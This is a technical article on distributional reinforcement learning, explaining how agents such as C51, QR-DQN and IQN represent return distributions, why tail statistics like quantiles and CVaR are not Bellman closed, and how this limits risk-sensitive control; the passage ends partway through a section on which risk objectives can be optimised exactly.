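# Limits of distributional reinforcement learning for risk-sensitive control

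## Return distributions, tail risk and the agents that learn them

Distributional reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the whole probability distribution of its future reward, whereas most reinforcement learning uses only the average. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) trace the idea to papers from the 1970s and 1980s, and note that later researchers mostly used it for specific purposes such as risk-averse control. Their paper made it a general method for agents built on neural networks. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) later wrote the field's first comprehensive textbook, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

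A rare disaster barely changes the average return, but it does show up in the distribution of returns if that distribution is correct. People who build robots or driving software therefore have a reason to use the agent's predictions to detect and avoid danger. How far they can rely on those predictions depends on some definitions and on how the agents store what they learn.

### Returns and the two Bellman equations

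At each step an agent is in some state (the screen of a game, the readings of a robot's sensors). It picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a next state, usually with some randomness in both. The rule by which the agent picks is its policy. The return is the sum of rewards from a given point on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value. Higher returns are better throughout.

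Write Q(x, a) for the mean return after taking action a in state x and following a fixed policy from then on. The Bellman equation ties this number to the same number one step later:

Q(x, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(X′, A′)]

where X′ and A′ are the next state and the next action. Computing values at a state from the values already held for its successors goes by the name of dynamic programming. An agent that does not know the odds of its environment does something rougher. It takes one step, observes a reward and a next state, and nudges its prediction towards that reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. This is bootstrapping: the training target contains the agent's own later predictions, right or wrong.

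The distributional version drops the expectations. Let Z(x, a) be the random return itself. Then

Z(x, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(X′, A′)

where =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Suppose an action pays 1 and γ is 0.9, and the next state is, with equal odds, one where the return is certainly 10 or one where it is 0 or 20 on a fair coin. Discounting shrinks these outcomes to 9, 0 and 18, the reward shifts them to 10, 1 and 19, and the odds of the transition mix them. The result is 10 with probability one half, and 1 or 19 with probability one quarter each. The equation for the mean would have recorded only the figure 10.

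Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, each application of the distributional equation shrinks the distance between any guess and the true return distribution by at least the factor γ, so repeated application converges on the true distribution. This guarantee fails when the agent is also improving its policy. In their example, one state leads to another, where a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal odds. The risky action's average reward is higher by ε. An error of only 2ε in its predicted return can make the safe action look better, and the predicted distribution at the first state then becomes a certain return of 0, which is a distance of about 1 from the correct distribution. If ε is zero, some tie-breaking rules make the prediction alternate between the two distributions forever, even though its mean is correct at every step.

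The return distribution describes only the randomness of the environment under a given policy, not the agent's ignorance. This matters for safety because if a disaster has never occurred in training, the equation does not add it to the prediction.

### Measuring the bad tail

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, each of which ends the episode. Action A always returns 1. Action B returns 2 with probability 0.99 and −98 with probability 0.01. Both have mean 1, since 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 98 = 1, so a risk-neutral agent, which chooses by mean return only, has no reason to prefer either. Most people responsible for a machine would want it to take A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a less extreme example, with a choice between a certain 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200.

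Giving an agent that preference requires a statistic of the return, a number computed from its distribution, that depends on the −98. A low quantile is an obvious candidate, but it can miss the −98 entirely. The quantile at level τ is the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least τ. Only 1% of B's outcomes are disasters, so its 5% quantile is 2, which makes B look better than A.

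Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, repairs the fault by averaging over the tail. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes, or equivalently the average of all quantiles from level 0 up to α. For B at 5%, the worst twentieth of outcomes consists of the 1% that pay −98 and another 4% that pay 2:

(0.01 × (−98) + 0.04 × 2) / 0.05 = −18

For A, the CVaR is 1. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to optimise, in which CVaR is the largest value, over all thresholds s, of s minus 1/α times the expected shortfall below s. Setting s to the α-quantile always gives this maximum. For B, s = 2 gives an expected shortfall of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the CVaR is again 2 − 1/0.05 = −18. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α falls to 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome (*On the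 Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, 2025).

In a problem with many steps, "the worst 5%" is ambiguous. Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total return of the whole episode. Dynamic CVaR applies it at every step, to the reward plus the next step's CVaR value. For example, suppose an episode is two fair coin flips, each giving a reward of 0 or 1, with no discounting and α at 50%. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so static CVaR is 0.5, the average of the worst half. Dynamic CVaR is 0, because the worst half of each flip is 0. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes dynamic CVaR as the expected value if the worst share of transitions occurs at every step, which is extremely unlikely over a long episode.

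People who ask for few catastrophic episodes usually mean static CVaR, which is harder to optimise than dynamic CVaR. Lim and Malik point out that the best action late in an episode may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, because an agent with more reward can risk a gamble that an agent with less cannot. The current state alone does not include this information, so state augmentation adds the reward collected so far, or a threshold derived from it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls the added quantity "stock". Dynamic CVaR does not need this addition, but Lim and Malik find it hard to interpret, and in their examples it is too pessimistic in some problems and too optimistic in others.

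The Wasserstein-1 distance can be used to compare a learned distribution with the true one. It is the average gap between the two distributions' quantiles, taken over all levels. Between A and B the gap is 99 for the lowest 1% of levels and 1 for the rest, so the distance is 1.98. The measure is popular partly because it bounds the error in CVaR, as Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues (2024) note in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. The bound is loose for small tails. CVaR at level α averages over only a share α of the quantiles. In the worst case the whole discrepancy falls within that share, and the error in CVaR can reach the distance divided by α, which is twenty times the distance when α is 5%.

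### How C51, QR-DQN and IQN store a distribution

An exact return distribution can have any shape, so a computer cannot represent all of them. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason practical methods use approximations. After each update, the agent replaces the exact result with the nearest distribution its format can represent, a step called projection. The three main distributional agents differ mostly in this format. All three modify DQN, an earlier agent that learned to play Atari games by using a neural network to predict the mean return of each action.

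**C51**, from the 2017 paper by Bellemare and colleagues, fixes the possible returns in advance and learns their probabilities. It uses 51 values, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10, and for each action the network outputs 51 probabilities that add up to one. To learn from a single step, the agent takes the distribution it predicts for the next state, multiplies each of the 51 values by γ and adds the observed reward. The shifted values no longer fall on the grid, so C51 divides each one's probability between the two neighbouring grid points in proportion to closeness. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, the value 2 moves to 2.98, and C51 assigns 55% of its probability to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2, which keeps the mean at 2.98. Probability that falls beyond either end of the grid goes to the nearest end point. The network then adjusts its probabilities towards this target by minimising cross-entropy,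 the usual loss for classification.

This splitting spreads probability slightly outwards at each projection, and Rowland and colleagues showed on a chain of states that it makes C51's type of update overestimate the variance of the return. Bellemare and colleagues had already found that C51 often learned distributions close to bell curves, even though Atari games are deterministic, and they attributed this to their discretisation. Some of the spread reflected real uncertainty, though. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that the agent cannot observe, so the predicted distribution had two peaks.

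**QR-DQN**, described in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017), reverses this format by fixing the probabilities and learning the values. For each action, the network outputs N numbers, 200 in the Atari experiments, each representing an equal share 1/N of the probability. They estimate the quantiles at the midpoints of those shares, so with N = 200 the levels are 0.25%, 0.75%, 1.25% and so on. Using these midpoints minimises the Wasserstein-1 distance to the exact distribution. The method does not need a range of values set beforehand.

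The learning rule is quantile regression. In its simplest form, the estimate at level τ moves up by a small step times τ when a sampled target lies at or above it, and down by the same step times 1 − τ when the target lies below. At the 5% level, one sample below the estimate lowers it as much as nineteen samples above raise it, so the estimate settles where 5% of samples fall below it. The targets are bootstrapped. Each is the observed reward plus γ times one of the N values predicted for the next state, and the agent compares every current value with every target. Dabney and colleagues also tried a smoothed loss that behaves like an asymmetric squared error for small errors. It scored somewhat better on Atari, but the estimates it settles on are no longer exact quantiles.

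For a fixed policy, they proved that the update and projection together still converge to a single fixed point, which need not equal the true return distribution.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced **IQN**, which takes the quantile level τ as an input instead of using a fixed list of levels. Given a state and any τ between 0 and 1, the network estimates that quantile for each action. It therefore represents the whole quantile function, with an accuracy that depends on the network's size and training. In training, the agent draws one random batch of levels for the current prediction and another for the next state's, forms all the pairs, and applies the same quantile loss as QR-DQN. To choose an action, it draws 32 levels at random and averages the corresponding values. Eight levels per update gave most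 of the benefit in long-run scores, but with eight uniform draws, only about one update in thirteen includes any level below 1%, where B's disaster lies.

The two-action example shows how the formats alone affect a tail. The figures below assume perfect knowledge of A and B, perfect projection and no learning error.

| Storage format | Mean of A | Mean of B | 5% CVaR of A | 5% CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
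| Exact distribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | −18 |
| 51 values from −10 to 10 (C51) | 1 | 1.88 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 51 values from −100 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −19.6 |
| 200 quantiles (QR-DQN) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −18 |
| 32 quantiles | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

C51's usual grid clips the −98 to −10, so a risk-neutral agent that should be indifferent prefers the gamble. A wider grid can represent the −98, but its spacing is coarser, so the sure payment of 1 appears to vary. With 200 quantiles, two of the levels fall inside the worst 1%, and the gamble is represented correctly. With 32, the number that Dabney and colleagues used for QR-DQN's learning rule in a small gridworld test, the lowest level is about 1.6%, and the −98 is lost entirely. These errors don't rule out either format, since Bellemare and colleagues chose their grid for Atari and a designer could choose another, but the designer would have to know about the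 −98 to do so.

### From the mean to the tail

In their standard form, all three agents ignore most of this detail when choosing actions. They pick the action whose distribution has the highest mean, both when acting and when selecting the next action for the training target. The 2017 paper on C51 left choosing actions by the full distribution to future work. The QR-DQN paper did the same a few months later, and called a richer class of policies the most exciting prospect. The agents still outscored DQN by a wide margin, for reasons that have little obvious connection with risk.

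IQN made risk-sensitive control easy. Dabney and colleagues observed that the policies of earlier distributional agents were "based entirely on the mean of the return distribution", and that a network which accepts any quantile level offers a simple alternative. Averaging its predictions over levels drawn evenly from 0 to 1 gives the mean, while drawing the levels only from 0 to 0.05 gives the 5% CVaR. The agent then takes the action with the highest average, and nothing else in it has to change. With accurate predictions for A and B, an agent using the 5% CVaR compares 1 with −18 and chooses A. Other ways of drawing the levels produce other attitudes to risk, including one fitted to human choices between gambles and some that favour risky actions.

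The paper did not show that an agent following this rule ends up with the lowest risk, or even settles on any definite objective. Its closing discussion lists that among the open questions. (Lim and Malik later showed that for CVaR the rule can miss both the static and the dynamic optimum.)

Use of these methods has outpaced the theory. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) lists successors from 2020 to 2024, and *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) still describes CVaR on a learned return distribution as a common approach in robotics, used for pursuit, four-legged walking and navigation. Some of these systems train in the ordinary risk-neutral way and switch to CVaR only on deployment. One navigation method lowers the CVaR level as obstacles come nearer,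 which makes it act more cautiously. Switching on deployment is convenient because one trained network can serve any degree of caution, but the learned distributions still describe the future under a mean-maximising policy, while the machine is now following a different one.

Other users treat the return distribution as a measurement, without changing the policy. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, mentions people who plot return distributions to explain an agent's behaviour and people who monitor them as safety signals, for instance in autonomous driving. A distributional agent always outputs a valid probability distribution, whether or not anything in the environment corresponds to it.

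All these uses depend on whether the learned tail is accurate. If the agent assigns B a 1% chance of −98, then −98 should turn up about once in a hundred tries. Anyone who acts on the tail also needs to know whether choosing by it lowers the risk of the whole episode. Even an agent with perfect predictions can follow a rule whose choices combine over many steps into a risky episode. An agent with an inaccurate tail may also behave more safely by luck, for example because any kind of caution keeps it alive longer in a particular game.

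## Theory: which statistics of the return can be computed exactly

An agent that bootstraps updates its estimates from the numbers it stores for the next state, perhaps 51 probabilities or 200 quantiles, rather than from the true return distribution. Even if the policy is fixed, every state and action has its own table entry, and the transition and reward probabilities are known, so that there is no approximation error from a neural network, these numbers are not enough to compute quantiles or CVaR exactly, and more training does not help. They are enough to compute the mean, as the Bellman equation shows.

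### Bellman closedness

Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if the same formula, in every environment, gives their values at a state from the reward, the discount factor and the same statistics at the next states. The mean alone is Bellman closed.

Each backward step of the distributional Bellman equation performs two operations. It rescales and shifts the outcomes, and it mixes the return distributions of the possible next states. Either operation can prevent a statistic from being computed exactly, and which one does so depends on the statistic.

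Moments survive both. The k-th moment of the return is the average of its k-th power, so the first moment is the mean. For the second, expand the square:

(r + γZ)² = r² + 2rγZ + γ²Z²

and take averages:

E[(r + γZ)²] = r² + 2rγ E[Z] + γ² E[Z²]

The right-hand side contains only the reward, γ and the first two moments of the return at the next state. When there are several possible next states, these moments are the weighted averages of the moments at each state. In the earlier example, an action gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the two equally likely next states return either a certain 10 or a coin flip between 0 and 20. Their second moments are 100 and 200, which average 150, and both means are 10. The formula gives 1 + 18 + 121.5 = 140.5, which is the second moment of the true distribution (10 half the time, and 1 or 19 a quarter of the time each). Subtracting the square of the mean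 leaves a variance of 40.5.

The second moment alone is not closed, because updating it also requires E[Z]. Suppose the return from one state is always 2, and the return from another is 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both returns have a second moment of 4. Adding a reward of 1, without discounting, makes the first return always 3 and the second either 3 or −1. The same second moment of 4 therefore becomes 9 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it isn't enough to determine the new value.

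The same expansion works for higher powers, so the first K moments are closed for any K. The variance is closed together with the mean, as Sobel showed in 1982, but not alone. Cho, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Bellman Unbiasedness*, illustrate this with one next state that returns 0 or 2 with equal probability and another that returns k or k + 2 with equal probability. Each has variance 1, but an even mixture has variance 1 + k²/4, which is 1 if k is 0 and 26 if k is 10.

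### Why a tail quantile is not closed

Multiplying every outcome by γ and adding r changes each quantile in the same way, so quantiles can be updated exactly for rewards and discounting. However, the quantile of a mixture of return distributions generally can't be computed from the same quantile of each component.

Suppose a start state leads with equal probability to a risky state or a safe state, with no reward on the way and no discounting. The safe state always gives a reward of 10. The risky state gives −100 with some probability and 10 otherwise. The aim is to compute the 10% quantile of the return at the start state from the 10% quantiles at the two next states.

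| Chance of −100 in the risky state | 10% quantile, risky state | 10% quantile, safe state | Chance of −100 from the start | 10% quantile, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −100 | 10 | 12.5% | −100 |
| 15% | −100 | 10 | 7.5% | 10 |

The inputs are the same in both rows but the correct answers differ by 110, so any formula that uses only the 10% quantiles must be wrong in at least one of the two environments. The same is true of CVaR at 10%. In both rows it is −100 for the risky state and 10 for the safe one, but at the start it is −100 in the first row and −72.5 in the second.

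Storing more quantiles shrinks the problem but doesn't remove it. QR-DQN's 200 quantiles sit at levels 0.25%, 0.75% and so on. Suppose the risky state pays −100 with probability 0.6% in one case and 0.4% in another, and pays 10 otherwise. In both cases, its lowest quantile is −100 and the other 199 are 10. The start state leads to the risky state half the time, so its probability of a −100 return is 0.3% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. Its lowest quantile should therefore be −100 in the first case and 10 in the second. But the 400 quantiles stored for the two possible next states are the same in both cases, so an update that uses only those quantiles can't distinguish them.

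Rowland and colleagues proved the general result with a similar construction that works for any number of quantiles K. In one version, the two next states pay rewards spread evenly over an interval. In the other, they pay one of K evenly spaced values, chosen so that every stored quantile is the same as in the first. At the state before the split, the lowest quantile is twice as large in the first version as in the second. This rules out nonlinear formulas as well as linear ones, because the two environments agree on every stored number but differ in the correct answer. Cho and colleagues object that the counterexample is invalid because a quantile of a mixture is not the mixture of the quantiles, but the counterexample does not assume that it is.

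Cho and colleagues prove that quantiles can't be computed exactly even if a finite set of other statistics, such as the variance or the probabilities of a few particular outcomes, is stored with them. In the example above, the safe state's return is never lower than the risky state's, so the worst tenth of outcomes at the start are the risky state's worst fifth. The 10% quantile at the start is therefore the risky state's *20%* quantile. If the start led to the risky state only one time in five, the 10% quantile at the start would be the risky state's median. If the other state were instead worse than the risky one, and the start led there 5% of the time, it would be the risky state's quantile at about 5.3%. The formula has to work for all odds, so it needs the risky state's quantiles at every level, which amounts to its whole distribution.

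Their own proof uses two equally likely next states, one of which has many possible returns. By changing the probabilities of the other state's returns, they can make the quantile of the mixture equal many different returns in turn. A set of statistics that always gave the right quantile would have to identify all those returns, however many there were, and they conclude that no finite set can. This conclusion also requires the extra statistics to be reasonably well behaved, because a single real number can in principle encode a long list of others (for instance, by interleaving their digits). That assumption is mild for anything an agent could learn from noisy data.

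Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) had noted in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that neither quantiles nor CVaR were known to belong to any closed set. The reasoning about odds also applies to CVaR. In the example, the 10% CVaR at the start equals the risky state's 20% CVaR. Knowing CVaR at every level is equivalent to knowing the whole distribution.

### Only moments are closed among averages

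Quantiles fail at mixing, but a large family of statistics never does: those of the form E[h(Z)], the average of a fixed function h of the return. Moments belong to this family, with h(x) = xᵏ. So does the probability that the return falls below −50, where h is 1 below −50 and 0 elsewhere. Safety engineers often want to know the probability of a disaster, so it would be useful if this statistic were closed.

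The probability that the return falls below −50 can't be computed from the same probability at the next state, because the reward shifts the threshold. Without discounting, if the agent receives −10 now, the return is below −50 when the remainder is below −40. If it receives −3, the remainder has to be below −47. An agent that stores only the probability of falling below −50 has neither of these probabilities. It could add the thresholds −40 and −47, but each of those needs further thresholds at the next state.

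The central theorem in the paper by Rowland and colleagues shows that this problem is nearly universal, because the only closed finite sets of statistics of the form E[h(Z)] are those equivalent to the moments up to some order. Two sets are equivalent if every statistic in each is a linear combination of the statistics in the other, plus a constant. For example, the mean and E[Z² − 3Z] form a closed set because we can compute the first two moments from them.

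The proof turns a question about probability into one about functions. Suppose the statistics given by h₁, …, h_K are closed. Then E[h₁(r + γZ)] must be some function of E[h₁(Z)], …, E[h_K(Z)]. Both sides respond linearly when one mixes two distributions of Z, so the function can only be a weighted sum plus a constant:

E[h₁(r + γZ)] = a₀ + a₁ E[h₁(Z)] + … + a_K E[h_K(Z)]

The weights may depend on r and γ but not on the distribution of Z. Now let Z be a certain return x. The expectations disappear:

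h₁(r + γx) = a₀ + a₁ h₁(x) + … + a_K h_K(x) for every x

So if we stretch the graph of any of the K functions h₁, …, h_K and slide it sideways by any amount, the result is still a combination of the same K functions and a constant.

Very few collections of functions have this property. A step function, such as the one for "below −50", fails at once: sliding it gives a step at a new place, and no finite number of steps can reproduce a step at every place. In 1970 the mathematician Engert had characterised all finite-dimensional spaces of functions that are closed under sliding. They consist of combinations of terms of the form

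xˡ exp(λx)

where l is a whole number and λ may be complex, which brings in sines and cosines. Polynomials are the case λ = 0. Sliding x² by r gives x² + 2rx + r², so a closed set that contains the second moment must also contain the first, which is the pattern that appeared when expanding the square.

Discounting then rules out the exponentials. Replacing x with γx turns exp(λx) into exp(λγx), an exponential with a different rate. If λ is −0.1 and γ is 0.9, an agent needs the rate −0.09 at the next state, −0.081 at the one after, and so on. No finite set contains all these rates unless λ is 0, so only the polynomials remain.

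Without discounting, nothing changes the rate. For any fixed λ,

E[exp(λ(r + Z))] = exp(λr) E[exp(λZ)]

so the agent multiplies the stored number by a factor that depends only on the reward. Marthe and colleagues proved the wider statement that, for episodes of fixed length without discounting, the averages of Zᵏ exp(λZ) for k from 0 to n are closed together.

This exception matters for risk because an exponential with negative λ gives great weight to bad outcomes. It is usually written as the exponential utility, (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × return)], which is on the same scale as the return. The earlier gamble with a 1% chance of −98 has a mean of 1, but its exponential utility at λ = −0.1 is about −52. Without discounting, an agent can compute this utility exactly from one stored value per state. With discounting, it must also track time, using the rate λ at the first step, λγ at the second and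 so on. The standard deep agents discount and do not keep such a schedule.

Exact moments constrain the tail of the return only weakly. The same gamble and a fair coin flip between −8.95 and 10.95 both have mean 1 and variance 99, but the 5% CVaR is −18 for the gamble and −8.95 for the coin flip. An agent that knew only the mean and variance, even exactly, could not tell which it faced. More moments would separate the two, but high moments are hard to handle. *Distributional Bellman Operators over Mean Embeddings* (2023), which derives the same restriction to moments for a related class of algorithms, warns that moments differ so much in size that learning many of them together is difficult. For this gamble, the fourth moment is about 920,000 and the tenth about 8 × 10¹⁷.

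### What this means for C51

The theorem applies directly to C51. Rowland and colleagues showed that the probabilities in its stored distribution are equivalent to a set of statistics, each the average of a simple function of the return. Each function is 1 up to one grid point, falls linearly to 0 at the next, and stays there, so it approximates a test of whether the return is below a given value. These functions are not polynomials, so C51's statistics are not Bellman closed.

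C51 can record risk where there is none. Suppose its grid consists of whole numbers, there is no discounting, and the return from the next state is always 1.5. C51 stores this as a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 2, exactly as it would store a real coin flip between 1 and 2. If the agent receives a reward of 0.5 one step earlier, the true return from that step is always 2. But C51 shifts its stored values to 1.5 and 2.5, splits each between the neighbouring grid points, and gets a 25% chance of 1, a 50% chance of 2 and a 25% chance of 3. It cannot correct this error because it no longer has the information that would distinguish a certain 1.5 from the coin flip.

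For a fixed policy, C51's updates preserve the exact expected return as long as no returns fall outside the grid, because the mean is a linear combination of C51's stored statistics and is closed on its own. QR-DQN does not guarantee an exact mean. With 200 quantiles, it represents an action that pays 1 with probability 1/800 and otherwise 0 as one that always pays 0. The agent would therefore prefer a certain payment of 1/1600, which is worth half as much on average.

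Rowland and colleagues stress that such errors occur even with a simple table of states and a fully visible environment. To reduce them, the agent has to store more or different statistics, because larger networks, better optimisers and longer training address other errors.

### Worst cases, and learning from samples

The theorem on moments covers only statistics of the form E[h(Z)]. Cho and colleagues point out that some other statistics are closed, such as the maximum and minimum possible return. The minimum possible return at a state is the reward plus γ times the minimum possible return from the next state, minimized over every reward and next state that can occur. This calculation depends on which rewards and next states are possible, but not on how likely they are.

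Dynamic programming can therefore compute one statistic of the extreme tail exactly, the minimum, with or without discounting. But the minimum is a blunt statistic, because the gamble's minimum is −98 whether the disaster happens once in a hundred tries or once in a billion, and in most physical environments some sequence of events ends in disaster under any policy.

The minimum also has a practical defect. All the calculations so far require the probability of each next state, but a learning agent only sees samples. Cho and colleagues therefore propose a second condition, Bellman unbiasedness. Suppose the agent draws k next states at random and has the stored statistics for each. The statistics are Bellman unbiased if there is a way to combine those k sets that gives, on average over the draws, the correct statistics of the mixture over all next states.

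The agent can estimate moments by averaging the samples. To estimate the mean and variance together, it can average the sampled means for the mean, and add the average of the sampled variances to the sample variance of the means for the variance (dividing by k − 1, where k is the number of samples). Sampling fails for the minimum. If a disastrous next state has a probability of 1%, 37% of batches of 100 samples do not contain it, and the smallest value in those batches is too high.

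No correction can make an estimate of the minimum or a quantile from k samples correct on average for every probability p of the disastrous state. The average estimate is a polynomial in p, so it changes gradually with p. But the true minimum drops abruptly as soon as p rises above zero, and a quantile jumps when p crosses the quantile's level.

Cho and colleagues conclude that, with discounting, only moments, or sets equivalent to them such as the mean with the variance, satisfy both conditions. Their result extends the earlier theorem to many statistics that are not simple averages.

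| Statistics stored | Closed with discounting? | Closed without discounting? | Unbiased from sampled next states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First L moments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean and variance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E[exp(λZ)] for one nonzero λ | No | Yes | Yes |
| C51's probabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum or maximum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any finite set of quantiles | No | No | No |

How much the sampling column matters depends on the purpose. Cho and colleagues need unbiasedness to prove that their algorithm, which learns several moments by least squares, explores efficiently. The algorithm chooses actions by its estimate of the mean plus an exploration bonus, so the guarantee covers the *average* return and not the tail. Practical agents can work without unbiasedness. QR-DQN moves each quantile estimate a little after each sample instead of combining sampled quantiles into an unbiased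 one, and Rowland and colleagues note that the direction of this movement is correct on average for the given target. Sampling noise can therefore average out over many small updates, but the error from a set of statistics that is not closed remains, because the target itself is wrong.

### Rebuilding a distribution before each update

Since the useful tail statistics are not closed, an agent that learns them has to fill in the missing information, which Rowland and colleagues call imputation. Before each update, the agent constructs a full distribution that has exactly the statistics stored at the next state. It applies the reward, the discount and the mixing to this distribution, then computes the new statistics from the result.

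QR-DQN turns its stored statistics into a distribution without any visible extra step. It treats its 200 stored numbers as 200 equally likely outcomes, and the resulting distribution has those numbers as its quantiles at the chosen levels. C51's probabilities likewise describe a distribution that reproduces its statistics. Stored statistics cannot always be treated as outcomes, however, and Rowland and colleagues found out what happens when they cannot.

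One alternative to learning quantiles is to learn expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. The expectile at level τ is the point e for which τ times the average amount by which returns exceed e equals (1 − τ) times the average amount by which they fall short of it. Expectiles looked promising because the expectile at τ = 0.5 is the mean, which an ordinary agent maximises. The obvious algorithm replaces the loss in QR-DQN with an asymmetric squared error and changes nothing else.

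Take a last state that pays 0 or 1 on a fair coin. Its expectiles at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 happen to be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent learns them correctly from the observed rewards. Now let another state lead to it, with no reward and no discounting. The true distribution there is the same coin flip, so the expectiles should not change. But the naive agent treats 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as three equally likely outcomes. These are less spread out than 0 and 1, and their outer expectiles are closer together still:

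| Steps before the payment | True expectiles | Naive estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.21, 0.5, 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.48, 0.5, 0.52 |

Ten steps before the payment, the agent predicts a return of 0.5 with near certainty. The mean is correct, but the prediction shows almost none of the risk. Rowland and colleagues call this a "type error", in the programmer's sense, because the algorithm uses a statistic where it should use an outcome.

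The same collapse appeared in simulation. In one test, an agent moves along a chain of 15 states. Each move forward succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns the agent to the start. The reward is 1 for reaching the end and -1 for landing back at the start. Each method was trained for 30,000 steps, and the true expectiles were estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. The naive method's nine expectiles at the start state collapsed towards each other, and its error grew with the distance to the goal and with the number of expectiles. The error stayed low throughout when the agent searched, before each update, for a set of equally weighted outcomes whose expectiles matched the stored ones.

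The finding also affects standard QR-DQN. Its smoothed loss produces estimates that are not exact quantiles, but the algorithm treats them as outcomes. On the same chain, constructing a proper distribution first greatly reduced the error in those estimates.

The problem would not have shown up reliably in game scores. Rowland and colleagues also built deep versions of both expectile methods and tested them on 57 Atari games. The version with imputation had the best average score relative to humans, but the naive version reached a higher maximum score than QR-DQN in 22 of the games.

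Imputation prevents the collapse, but it does not make a set of statistics closed, because many distributions fit the same statistics and imputation constructs only one of them. Suppose an agent stores five quantiles, at levels 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. In the example with the risky state, it stores −100 once and 10 four times, whether the true chance of disaster is 25% or 15%. QR-DQN's construction assigns disaster a 20% chance in both cases, which gives a 10% chance of −100 from the start state, where the true chance is 12.5% or 7.5%. This is a sensible guess given only the stored quantiles.

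### Where exactness fails and approximation does not

These theorems rule out a formula that is exact in every environment, but they don't show that learned tails must be badly wrong. A guess like the 20% above may be good enough. Rowland and colleagues remark that the distributions these agents learn are often accurate, and they proved that storing more statistics can make the average error across them arbitrarily small. However, the error at one level can still be large when the average is small, which is a serious problem for anyone who cares only about the lowest level.

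Quantiles can also be passed backwards without loss when the environment and policy are both deterministic, because there are no return distributions to mix. The difficulty grows with branching and is worst where a rare branch leads to a state with its own rare disasters.

IQN falls partly outside the theory because the theorems concern finite sets of statistics, while IQN accepts any quantile level as input. The full set of quantiles describes the whole distribution, which is closed under the Bellman update. However, a real network can only approximate that set, and Rowland and colleagues left the analysis of this case to later work.

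These limits apply only to methods that bootstrap from stored summaries of the return. With a fixed policy and a simulator, one can instead run complete episodes, record the total return of each, and take the 10% quantile. This estimate doesn't depend on closedness because it doesn't bootstrap. Its error shrinks as the number of episodes grows, but estimating the risk of a disaster that happens once in ten thousand episodes requires many episodes.

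## Theory: which risk objectives can be optimised exactly

Running complete episodes measures the tail of the return distribution for one fixed policy, but a designer who wants a safe policy must choose from a very large number of them. With 20 states, 10 steps and two actions, there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) ways to assign an action to every state at every step. Dynamic programming avoids searching through them all by starting at the last step, picking the best action in each state, and moving back one step at a time without revisiting the later choices. This always finds the best policy for the mean return, but for most risk measures it may not, even if every return distribution is known exactly.

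### Planning backwards with perfect distributions

To separate this problem from storage errors, Marthe and colleagues analysed an idealised algorithm that knows all the probabilities in the environment and keeps exact return distributions, with no projection. Nobody could run it on a large problem, because the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Episodes have a fixed length and there is no discounting. Given a statistic s to maximise, the algorithm works as follows:

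1. After the last step, the return from every state is 0.
2. One step earlier, for each state and action, it mixes the return distributions of the possible next states according to their probabilities, and adds the reward.
3. In each state, it picks the action whose distribution has the highest s, and keeps that distribution for the state.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the first step of the episode.

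The statistic s is Bellman optimisable if, in every environment, the algorithm's result is the highest value of s that any policy could achieve from each state and step. Practical agents have less information than this algorithm, so if a statistic is not Bellman optimisable, no exact Bellman recursion can use it to choose actions.

Exact optimisation is a different property from Bellman closedness, which concerns evaluating a fixed policy. The mean and variance together are Bellman closed, so an agent can compute "mean minus half the variance" exactly for any policy. But choosing actions by that score can still produce the wrong policy.

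### Two conditions on the objective

Step 2 of the algorithm applies the distributional Bellman equation, which mixes the distributions of the next states and adds the reward. Marthe and colleagues derived one necessary condition from each of these operations.

The mixing leads to the **independence** condition. If s ranks one distribution at least as high as another, then mixing both with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, must not reverse the order. The algorithm needs this because it picks an action in each next state without considering what happens in the others. (The paper prints the condition with strict inequalities, which fail trivially when the third distribution has all the weight. The proof uses "at least as high".)

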